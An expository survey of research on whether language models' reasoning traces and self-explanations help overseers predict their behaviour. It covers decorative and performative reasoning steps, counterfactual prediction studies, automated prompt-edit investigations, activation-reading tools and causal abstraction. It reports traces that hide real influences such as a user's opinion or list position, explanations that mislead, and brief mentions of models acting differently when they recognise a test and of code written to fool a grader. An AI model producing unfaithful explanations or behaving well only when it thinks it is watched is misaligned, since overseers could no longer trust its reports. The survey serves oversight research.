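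Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a trace where the answer becomes fixed. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In the median trace from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the jump came nearer the middle of the trace than the end, though this varied a lot between models. Google's Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

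The sentences after the jump often express doubt or check earlier work, but they hardly changed the answer the model gave when forced to answer. In a second test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers altered some of the numbers in its traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it.

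The design of this comparison made damage after the jump less likely to change the answer than damage before it. When the later steps were damaged, the model could still read the intact earlier ones, but when the earlier steps were damaged, there was no later text that could have corrected the error. The model doesn't ignore the later text completely, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling this text useless because it might affect the model's confidence or what it writes in a later exchange. They also excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, where the answer might have been settled from the beginning.

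Forcing an answer and sampling continuations can give opposite results for the same step. Before the loan model has calculated half of 40,000, it may be unable to give a reliable answer immediately, although it would almost certainly reach the refusal if it continued. The calculation then raises forced confidence sharply but has almost no advantage. Saying that the answer was "already settled" can therefore mean that the model could already give it, or only that the model would almost certainly reach it later.

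Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small changes to the numbers in a step and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If the two effects are $E_{\text{intact}}$ and $E_{\text{altered}}$, the step's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

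The second test addresses the kind of overdetermination that hid the importance of Dana's debts. If a trace calculates a figure and later checks it, damaging only the check may change nothing, because the model can still use the original figure. If the original figure is damaged, however, the model may rely on the check.

Even by this more generous measure, many steps had almost no effect. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so they moved confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. For the much larger Kimi-K2.6, the share was about 35%. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, so these steps had little effect even in combination.

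Low-scoring and high-scoring steps alternated throughout the traces, and later steps tended to score higher. That seems to contradict Scalena and colleagues, who found little effect late in the trace. Differences between the tests probably explain most of the discrepancy. A late sentence that restates the result adds nothing to an intact trace, but it can preserve the answer when everything before it is damaged. Scalena and colleagues' truncation test measures only what a sentence adds to an intact trace, while Zhao and colleagues' score also includes what it adds to a damaged one.

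Both of these studies make the model answer early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activations at each step to estimate how strongly the model already favours the correct answer, and compares this with whether the text has stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches detected, 58.0% were steps where the written deliberation continued while the estimate hardly moved. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. Because the estimate tracks only the correct answer, it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is often the case an overseer cares about.

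### Limited readers or missing information

Readers may do so badly because, although the text contains the information they need, working out the answer takes more time or memory than they have. Or the text may lack that information, in which case even a reader with unlimited time and memory would fail.

The second explanation has to be at least partly right for effects on the final answer. The step "Half of 40,000 is 20,000" has an advantage of 0.01 for a model that writes it 99% of the time, but 0.6 for a weaker model that writes it 40% of the time and otherwise goes wrong. Both models could produce the same trace, so a reader who sees only the trace can't tell which advantage is correct, however carefully they read. They would need to know how the model that wrote it tends to continue.

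Zhao and colleagues showed the same thing without comparing two models. They took cases in which a trace contained a correct self-check but the model followed an earlier error and answered wrongly. They added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it processed the check. With the most effective setting, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The check's wording was the same before and after, so a reader could not have seen the change in its influence from the text.

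The critics were trained on thousands of steps from the model they judged, so their scores roughly indicate how much a reader who knows a model's habits can learn from its text. On traces with right answers, they still fell far short of the noise ceiling, and the largest critic was hardly better than the smallest despite having about 16 times as many weights. This suggests that limited capacity wasn't the main problem. A different training method might extract more, so these results don't prove that the text lacks the information.

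With wrong answers, training brought the critics' top choices up to the ceiling, so the text contained the information and the untrained judges had failed to use it. They lacked experience with the model more than capacity, and people might overcome this in the same way. If participants learned the correct answer after each of several hundred questions about one model, their improvement would show how much of their failure was due to wrong expectations. Levy and colleagues found that general familiarity with reasoning traces didn't help, but this isn't evidence that such feedback would fail, because someone can read many traces without learning what a deletion would have changed.

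Limits on working memory probably played only a small part in the 29% score. Participants could see the whole text, which was at most about 20 sentences long, and the sheep question is one of the few published examples where closer reading would clearly have been enough. But models in thinking mode can write more than 1,000 steps for a competition problem. At the participants' median of 44 seconds per question, judging 1,000 steps would take about 12 hours, and perhaps five of those steps would be consequential.

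## Predicting a language model from its explanations, or running the change instead

A reviewer can also use a reasoning trace, or a shorter explanation, to predict how the model would answer other questions. If a language model refuses Dana's loan and mentions her missed payments, the reviewer can predict what it would decide if she had missed none. Researchers can score this prediction against the model's answer to the changed question, without knowing what caused the refusal.

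### The two-phase test

In the first phase, the reviewer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. In the second phase, the reviewer also sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The value of the explanation is then

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}.$$

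Without the first phase, the explanation would get credit for predictions that people can make without it. Someone who thinks a model is competent can work out the right answer to the changed question and assume that the model will give it.

The comparison goes back to Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiments, which tested whether people predict a model better after seeing explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations of themselves in 2023, but their readers predicted only after seeing the explanation. Their precision score, the share of predictions that were right, therefore can't show how much the explanation added. They also defined generality, which measures how much the changed questions covered by an explanation differ from one another. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it also covers penguins and sparrows. If the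 model correctly denies that penguins can fly, the broader explanation loses precision.

### More confident, hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave both phases to 28 student volunteers, 22 of whom used language models regularly. Participants predicted how OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The explanations were either GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning or a justification it wrote after answering. Participants had to choose yes or no even if they were unsure, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write down their reasons.

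One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered "no". It gave as reasons that Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight, that they are awards, and that the game would damage them. In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This change removes some of the reasons and leaves others. As with Dana's two failed rules, a reader who knows all the reasons still doesn't know which of them would have been enough for a "no".

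The researchers took 50 questions and changed each in seven ways:

| Changed question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
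| Quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. If each phase had 700 answers, 100 for each type of change, and all of them were independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.026,$$

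or 2.6 points. The 95% range for the true gain therefore runs from about −3 to +7 points. The paper's "100 questions" per type could also mean 50 in each phase, in which case the standard error would be 3.7 points.

The answers in the two phases weren't independent, because participants saw the same questions in both. A better analysis would count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. With 700 answers per phase, the net improvement was about 14 answers, which would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 answers had changed in total. Hong and Roth don't report how many changed. Answers from the same person probably also resemble each other, which makes the estimate less certain.

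Hong and Roth call the improvement "modest and uneven" when they present these results, but they refer to "measurable accuracy gains" in their conclusion, and in their abstract they describe the gains as consistent for both people and AI judges. They acknowledge that their small sample limits their ability to detect small effects. "Modest and uneven" is closer to the data, though the study doesn't establish even a modest gain. It also can't rule out a gain of five points, which could be useful to an overseer.

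Confidence rose much more than accuracy, but the explanations may not account for the whole rise. The phase with explanations always came second, and no comparison group saw the questions twice without explanations. Some participants may have felt surer because they were seeing the questions again. This could also have improved their accuracy, so the two-point gain may overstate what the explanations contributed.

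People did best where they could repeat the model's original answer. In the paper's full question sets, the answer stayed the same for 60% to 65% of questions in the last three types of change, compared with 47% to 50% in the others. The instructions also suggested that similar questions would get similar answers. When a new condition was meant to reverse the answer, people did worse than chance in both phases. One participant noted that the explanation relied on all conditions being right, but the changed question altered one. An overseer asking a what-if question often has the same problem, because an explanation of the original case may not cover what has changed.

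Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, but they could mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### Larger gains for AI readers

Hong and Roth also gave the test to two AI judges. Explanations raised GPT-4.1's score by about 15 points and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 by about 30. However, the judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declined questions as wrong. In one condition, explanations raised the share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered from 77% to 92%, and its overall score from 66% to 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, its overall score would have risen by about 7 points instead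 of 15.

The AI judges gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time. Studies that use AI readers are therefore weak evidence about how much explanations help people.

The best favourable evidence comes from one such study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The models read short profiles and made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. For the changed cases, the study used other profiles from the same datasets that differed in at most two facts. Five AI models, rather than people, then predicted the decisions on 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without the explanation.

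Every model's explanations helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. A rise from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so its normalised gain is 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The equivalent figure for Hong and Roth's human participants is about 5%.

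This difference doesn't show that AI systems use explanations better than people do, because the two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Each of Mayne and colleagues' profiles contains only a few facts, so an explanation that names the important ones is easy to apply to a similar profile, while Hong and Roth's questions covered anything from zoos to aircraft. Giving people a sample of the profiles would show how much of the difference comes from the reader.

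Some explanations were also misleading. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that the car would stay on course.

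Some prediction errors come from randomness in the model rather than from a bad explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues recorded one output per case but checked the effect of randomness on two models. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for one and 91% for the other. The measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

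A model may have information about itself that other models lack. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had made the same decision. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points; for the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but the other model's still gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information about how capable models generally make such decisions.

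Another experiment by Hong and Roth supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an AI predictor had to reproduce three small models' answers to questions about a passage of text. When it read step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model, it matched that model's answers exactly 24 points more often. The same reasoning raised its exact matches with the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, so much of the gain must have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. Justifications written after the answer raised exact matches by only 3 to 4 points.

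### Training a model to admit what influenced it

If explanations leave out what a reader needs, developers could train models to include it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning traces that let another AI model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When a trace fails, the model rewrites it, and the researchers train on the rewritten version. AI systems made all the predictions here too.

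In one version of the experiment, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The predictor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the cue. The researchers scored it by

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influential cues it caught} \times \text{share of harmless cues it cleared}}.$$

A predictor that labels every cue influential scores zero, as does one that labels none influential. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the predictor identified 12% of influential cues before training and 87% afterwards, while mislabeling less than 3% of the others.

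In one prompt, a user asks whether it was unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no", and its trace mentioned the user's opinion but gave other reasons for the answer. After training, the model still answered "no", but its trace contained an argument that the act was unacceptable and a statement that the model would adjust its answer to the user's view. A reader could now tell that the answer would have been "yes" without the user's opinion.

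The gains were much smaller for more varied changes, such as asking the same question about a different object. This test was demanding because Hase and Potts kept only changed questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better traces. For cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%. So the method can teach a model to report a kind of influence that developers already suspect, but there is little evidence that it makes a model report influences they haven't thought of.

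### Running the change

A reviewer who can run the model doesn't need to predict its answer to a stated change. They can edit the prompt, collect some responses and count. Karvonen and colleagues automated this process in a pipeline called CHIVE, which produced the `randomNum` example. It has four steps:

1. Sampling: the model under study gives 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
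2. Screening: Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, looks for unexpected behaviour. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question that fits a single response, such as whether the response gives the wrong range for `randomNum`. This question stays the same throughout the investigation, so the rates are comparable.
3. Investigation: an AI agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one after another, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each.
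4. Verification: a separate AI judge checks whether each edit matches its description and whether the results support the proposed cause. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

The `randomNum` investigation shows why one edit isn't enough. Gemma's error rate fell from 87% to about 17% when only the `max` parameter was renamed, and to about 7% when only `min` was. The error therefore depended on both names, though someone who had tested only `max` might have blamed that name alone. In Dana's case, by contrast, either of the two problems was enough for a refusal. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%, so other names that suggest limits also cause the error. The agent ruled out the surrounding code because Gemma made the error even more often when given the function alone.

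An investigation of this kind cost about \$1.90 in Claude model charges, excluding the cost of running the model under study. For short prompts and frequent behaviours, making the change and running the model is therefore cheap, as well as more reliable than a person's prediction.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internal activations help an AI system predict the results. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and response and a description of one edit. It then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools:

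- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

The main score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random edit that matters than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the predictor scored 0.814 from the text alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. More queries and better instructions didn't help.

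The tools usually described the edited feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already read about both in the text. It lacked information about the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the feature as the cause in only 3 of 479 cases. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

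This tool also made the predictor more inclined to expect no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score, even though the predictor missed more real causes.

Karvonen and colleagues don't conclude that the tools are useless. The same kinds of tools have helped in tests where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual habit. In those tests, the tools can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is an obvious clue, but the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The study also excluded tools that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. It's unclear how well even a perfect reader could have done.

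In their blog post, the researchers say that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer signs in the activations. Anthropic uses such tools in its own safety reports, mostly on questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt. For now, the researchers treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. That seems right, because there is little reason to trust a tool on questions nobody can check if it doesn't improve predictions that can be checked.

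### Models that predict themselves

The results of thousands of edits can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at this, and on new investigations they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text.

The training also carried over to planted cues, which were not in the training data. Before training, the small model always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict on a moral question. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it did not. The large model still predicted a change too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

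To test for self-knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on identical data about one of the two. A model with information about itself that outsiders lack should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither model did. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own explanations. However, their outside models had seen only one decision by the model they were explaining, while Karvonen and colleagues' outsider had learned from about 24,000 examples. A model may start with some knowledge of its own habits that an outsider can learn from enough examples.

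Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Before training, their explanations didn't help AI predictors at all, unlike those in Mayne and colleagues' study. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the tasks explain the difference, since their own study covered odd behaviour on open-ended prompts rather than decisions about short profiles. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. A human overseer would probably find such explanations persuasive.

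### What is left for the reviewer

Running the model gives the result of a stated change, but somebody has to choose the change. Trying every possible edit is impractical for the reasons given earlier, so reviewers depend on good guesses. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can supply them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But four cases are few, and somebody had already found a cause in all of them, so the test can't measure how often models miss causes that nobody has thought of.

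The reviewer must also check that the edit changes only what it should. About 10% of the edits that Karvonen and colleagues checked had changed several things at once. When another agent carried out an edit from its written description, the result failed to recur in about 10% of cases. A description such as "make the athlete a musician" fits many different prompts, and the model may respond to a detail that the reviewer considers irrelevant.

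Reviewers can easily overinterpret even a clean result. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, and the reason in its reasoning trace for picking *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. The model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when it was at the top of the list, but in only 4 when it was at the bottom. Position clearly mattered, although it wasn't in the trace. But this edit alone doesn't show that fame was irrelevant, because the model might pick only famous shows from the top of the list. A reviewer would have to put an obscure show first to find out.

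Measuring rare behaviour requires far more runs. CHIVE leaves out anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, but overseers may worry most about something that happens once in a thousand. Thirty responses would have only a 3% chance of including such a case. A reviewer would need about 47,000 responses to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit halves the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. That may be practical when each response is a short paragraph, but it usually isn't when each is an hour of work by an AI agent with access to other software.

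Some changes can't be run. Dana has no access to the lender's model, and an agent's original situation may have included people and websites that have since changed. In other cases the model is available but nobody can isolate the supposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its output. A reviewer could remove the signs of a test, but doing so may also make the task easier, more urgent or more harmful. If the model then behaves differently, the reviewer still has to judge which of these changes was responsible.

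## When the parts of a system can be judged separately

A reviewer who can't run a change, or can't isolate the supposed cause, has to work out the effect by reasoning. Nobody can follow a large model's whole computation, but a reviewer might divide it into modules, judge each one separately, and combine the judgements.

### Nearly decomposable systems

The social scientist Herbert Simon made the classic case for judging parts separately in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, someone can solve one dial at a time, which takes only about 500 attempts.

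Simon also compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption, and any unfinished assembly then falls apart. One watchmaker builds the whole watch as a single assembly and succeeds in 44 attempts out of a million. The other builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups. This watchmaker completes nine assemblies out of ten and loses only a few parts' work at each interruption. Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

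The 44 in a million is also a reviewer's chance of making 1,000 inferences without a mistake at a 1% error rate, because both are $(1-p)^n$. If the reviewer can check each group of ten inferences before going on, they will redo about one group in ten and make about 1,100 inferences in total, plus the checks. Grouping doesn't help without the checks, because the chance of getting 100 groups of ten right is $(0.99^{10})^{100}$, which is the same as before. The reviewer needs something like the safe's click to confirm that each part is right.

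The parts of most systems also affect each other. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions within them, but not negligible. He describes a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through a summary, such as a room's average temperature.

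Suppose someone asks what would happen if a heater had been on in one cubicle. A reviewer can ignore the other rooms when predicting temperatures over the next hour. For the next week, they need a temperature reading from each room, but not from each cubicle.

Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that many natural ones are, because complex things evolve much faster when they are built from stable intermediate forms. His argument gives little reason to expect near decomposability in a neural network, since training adjusts all the weights together instead of joining finished parts. Simon also left open whether people can understand the world because it has this structure, or whether it only appears to have it because they miss the parts that don't. A researcher who finds neat modules in a network may have found only the parts that were easiest to understand.

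### What a narrow interface saves

A complete table for a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rows. Suppose the model is really a chain of five modules. Each has four inputs of its own and receives one bit, a single yes or no, from the module before it. A module's table then has at most $2^5 = 32$ rows, so all five tables together have at most

$$5 \times 2^5 = 160$$

rows. The interface width is the amount of information that passes from one module to another. If it is $w$ bits, the limit becomes $5 \times 2^{4+w}$:

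| Interface width | Rows at most | Working time at one minute per row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 160 | under 3 hours |
| 4 bits | 1,280 | 21 hours |
| 8 bits | 20,480 | 9 weeks |
| 12 bits | 327,680 | over 2.5 years |
| 16 bits | 5,242,880 | 42 years |

At 16 bits, dividing the system no longer reduces the total table length, because the fifth module could receive all 16 earlier inputs unchanged, and its table alone would be as long as the one for the undivided system.

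A narrow interface helps especially with what-if questions. If someone changes an input of the third module, the first two modules stay as they were. The reviewer looks up the third module's new row, and if its outgoing bit is the same as before, nothing later can change. Slack and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves which of a network's old values still mattered, but here the reviewer can tell from one bit.

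The chain also makes it easy to search for a change. For module $i$, let $c_i(b,b')$ be the smallest number of its own inputs that someone must change so that it sends $b'$ when it receives $b$. Let $B_i(b')$ be the smallest number of changes, in this module and all earlier ones, that makes it send $b'$. Then

$$B_i(b') = \min_b \left[B_{i-1}(b) + c_i(b,b')\right].$$

The reviewer reads $B_1$ for the first module directly from the table, then works along the chain to $B_5$, which gives the smallest number of changes that produces each output. If the smallest number that flips the output is three, the reviewer has also proved that no one or two changes would flip it. This question is NP-complete for multilayer networks in general, but here the reviewer needs 160 rows and a little arithmetic to answer it.

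### Simple parts that share their inputs

In this chain, each module has inputs that no other module uses. An ensemble, which is a group of models that vote on the output, shows what can happen otherwise. Each member may be simple and passes on only its vote, but all of them can read the same inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how hard it is to answer questions about ensembles of decision trees, perceptrons and neural networks. Their results for finding the smallest change that flips the output are:

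| Members of the ensemble | One model alone | Many very small models | A fixed number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | P | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | NP-complete | NP-complete, even with two |
| Neural networks | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An ensemble of trees or perceptrons is therefore hard even though each part is simple. Combining neural networks adds no new level of difficulty, because a single network is already hard and a computer can quickly rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network.

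The camera puzzle shows why many tiny trees are enough. Each corridor has a tree that checks the junctions at its two ends and votes "yes" if either has a camera. With three corridors, two more trees always vote "no", so a majority of the five votes "yes" only if every corridor is covered. Each tree is easy to understand at a glance, but finding the smallest change that turns the result from "no" to "yes", starting with no cameras, means finding the smallest set of cameras that covers the building. The trees can't be judged separately to find that set because one camera affects every corridor that meets at its junction.

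Two perceptrons can encode a different puzzle, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. For example, the list might be 3, 5, 9 and 12, and the total 14. One perceptron outputs "yes" if the chosen numbers add up to at least 14, and the other if they add up to at most 14. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, by choosing all the numbers for the first or none for the second, but to satisfy both, a reviewer has to find 5 and 9. No fast method is known for long lists of very large numbers. The puzzle is easy when the numbers are small, so this proof is little guide to how hard the problem is for two perceptrons with coarsely rounded weights.

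When there are only a few trees, a computer can try every combination of one leaf from each. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are $m^k$ combinations, so three trees of 100 leaves give a million and ten give $10^{20}$. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better for computing explanations than many shallow ones. A person reading the trees without a computer might well prefer the shallow ones.

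These are worst-case results about searching for changes and ruling them out. A reviewer who is told the change can still work out each member's new vote separately and count the votes.

### Simplifying before or after the change

So far, each module's table has been exactly right. A reviewer of a neural network would normally have a simplified description instead, and would need to know whether that description gives the right answers to what-if questions.

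Causal abstraction is a precise requirement for this. There are two ways to predict the result of an intervention in simple terms. One can intervene on the network and then simplify the result, or simplify the network first and make the corresponding change in the simple description. The description is a causal abstraction if both routes always lead to the same result. In a slightly simplified form of the definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, the requirement is

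$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)},$$

where $N_i$ is the network's state after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates that state into the simple terms, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the simple model, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the simple model's state after it. The equation has to hold for every intervention in an agreed set.

The lender's program can be written as a tiny network with two internal numbers:

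$$h_1 = \max(0,\ \text{missed payments} - 2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ \text{debts} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{income}).$$

The network refuses if $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. The simple description replaces each number with a yes or no: the applicant fails the payment rule if $h_1 > 0$, fails the debt rule if $h_2 > 0$, and is refused if they fail either rule. For Dana, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 10{,}000$, so she fails both.

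Now set $h_1$ to 0, as it would be for someone with a clean record:

- Intervene, then simplify: the sum is 10,000 and the network refuses. In simple terms, Dana passes the payment rule, fails the debt rule and gets a refusal.
- Simplify, then intervene: Dana fails both rules. Change the payment rule to "passes", and the description still gives a refusal because of the debt rule.

The results agree, and they still agree if $h_2$ also becomes 0, in which case both routes lead to an approval. The rule in Dana's letter fails this test because it predicts an approval once $h_1$ is 0.

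Replacing $h_1$ with another applicant's value is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues measure how good an abstraction is by the share of such swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. One of their examples is a small, hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs, but 531,441 ways to run one input while copying two internal values from two others. A computer can check all of these, but in a large network researchers can test only a sample, and a reviewer can't tell from a high average score whether the description is right about the one change they care about.

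### Values that no input produces

Suppose someone sets $h_1$ to −20,000. The sum is then −10,000, and the network approves Dana. Under the simple description, she passes the payment rule because $h_1$ isn't above zero, but she still fails the debt rule and is refused. The description is wrong for this intervention even though it is right for every possible application. Testing on applications could not have revealed the problem, because $h_1$ is never negative in normal use. In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the translation into simple terms covers only values that some input produces, so the description doesn't apply to −20,000.

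Researchers can easily leave that range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply an internal value by up to 15. They also prove that copying perfectly ordinary values can produce an abnormal state. Plot two activations as a point, and suppose the points for normal inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the centre. Take the first activation from the point furthest to the right, $(r, 0)$, and the second from the highest point, $(0, r)$. The combination $(r, r)$ is at a distance of

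$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, so it is outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a rectangle lined up with the axes. In such a rectangle, every pairing of ordinary values is itself ordinary, so a reviewer can safely change one activation without considering the other.

An abnormal state is often harmless because what is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues worry more about states that activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that does nothing on normal inputs. The output may then match the reviewer's prediction for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

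In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers set the threshold of each planted unit above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the units had no effect when the unedited model ran on those prompts. An edit to the model's activations could still push a unit past its threshold. If the edited model chose "she", but chose "he" once the researchers switched off the planted units, the edit had worked for the wrong reason, by activating those units.

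A common method called distributed alignment search trains an edit until the model gives the expected answers. On this task, for three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. Checking how close the edited activations were to the nearest normal ones didn't expose the problem, because the successes that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal than the rest. This preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, shows that hidden pathways can mislead researchers, but not how often they do. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of such pathways in the unmodified versions of three of the four models, though their test can miss some kinds.

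Unfamiliar inputs can cause similar trouble without any internal edit. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares small language models, trained on tasks such as matching brackets, with versions whose internal states were simplified. The two agreed less on inputs that tested whether the model had learned a general rule than on familiar ones. In some cases the simplified version handled the new inputs better than the original, so a reviewer relying on the simplified version would have expected the model to succeed where it failed.

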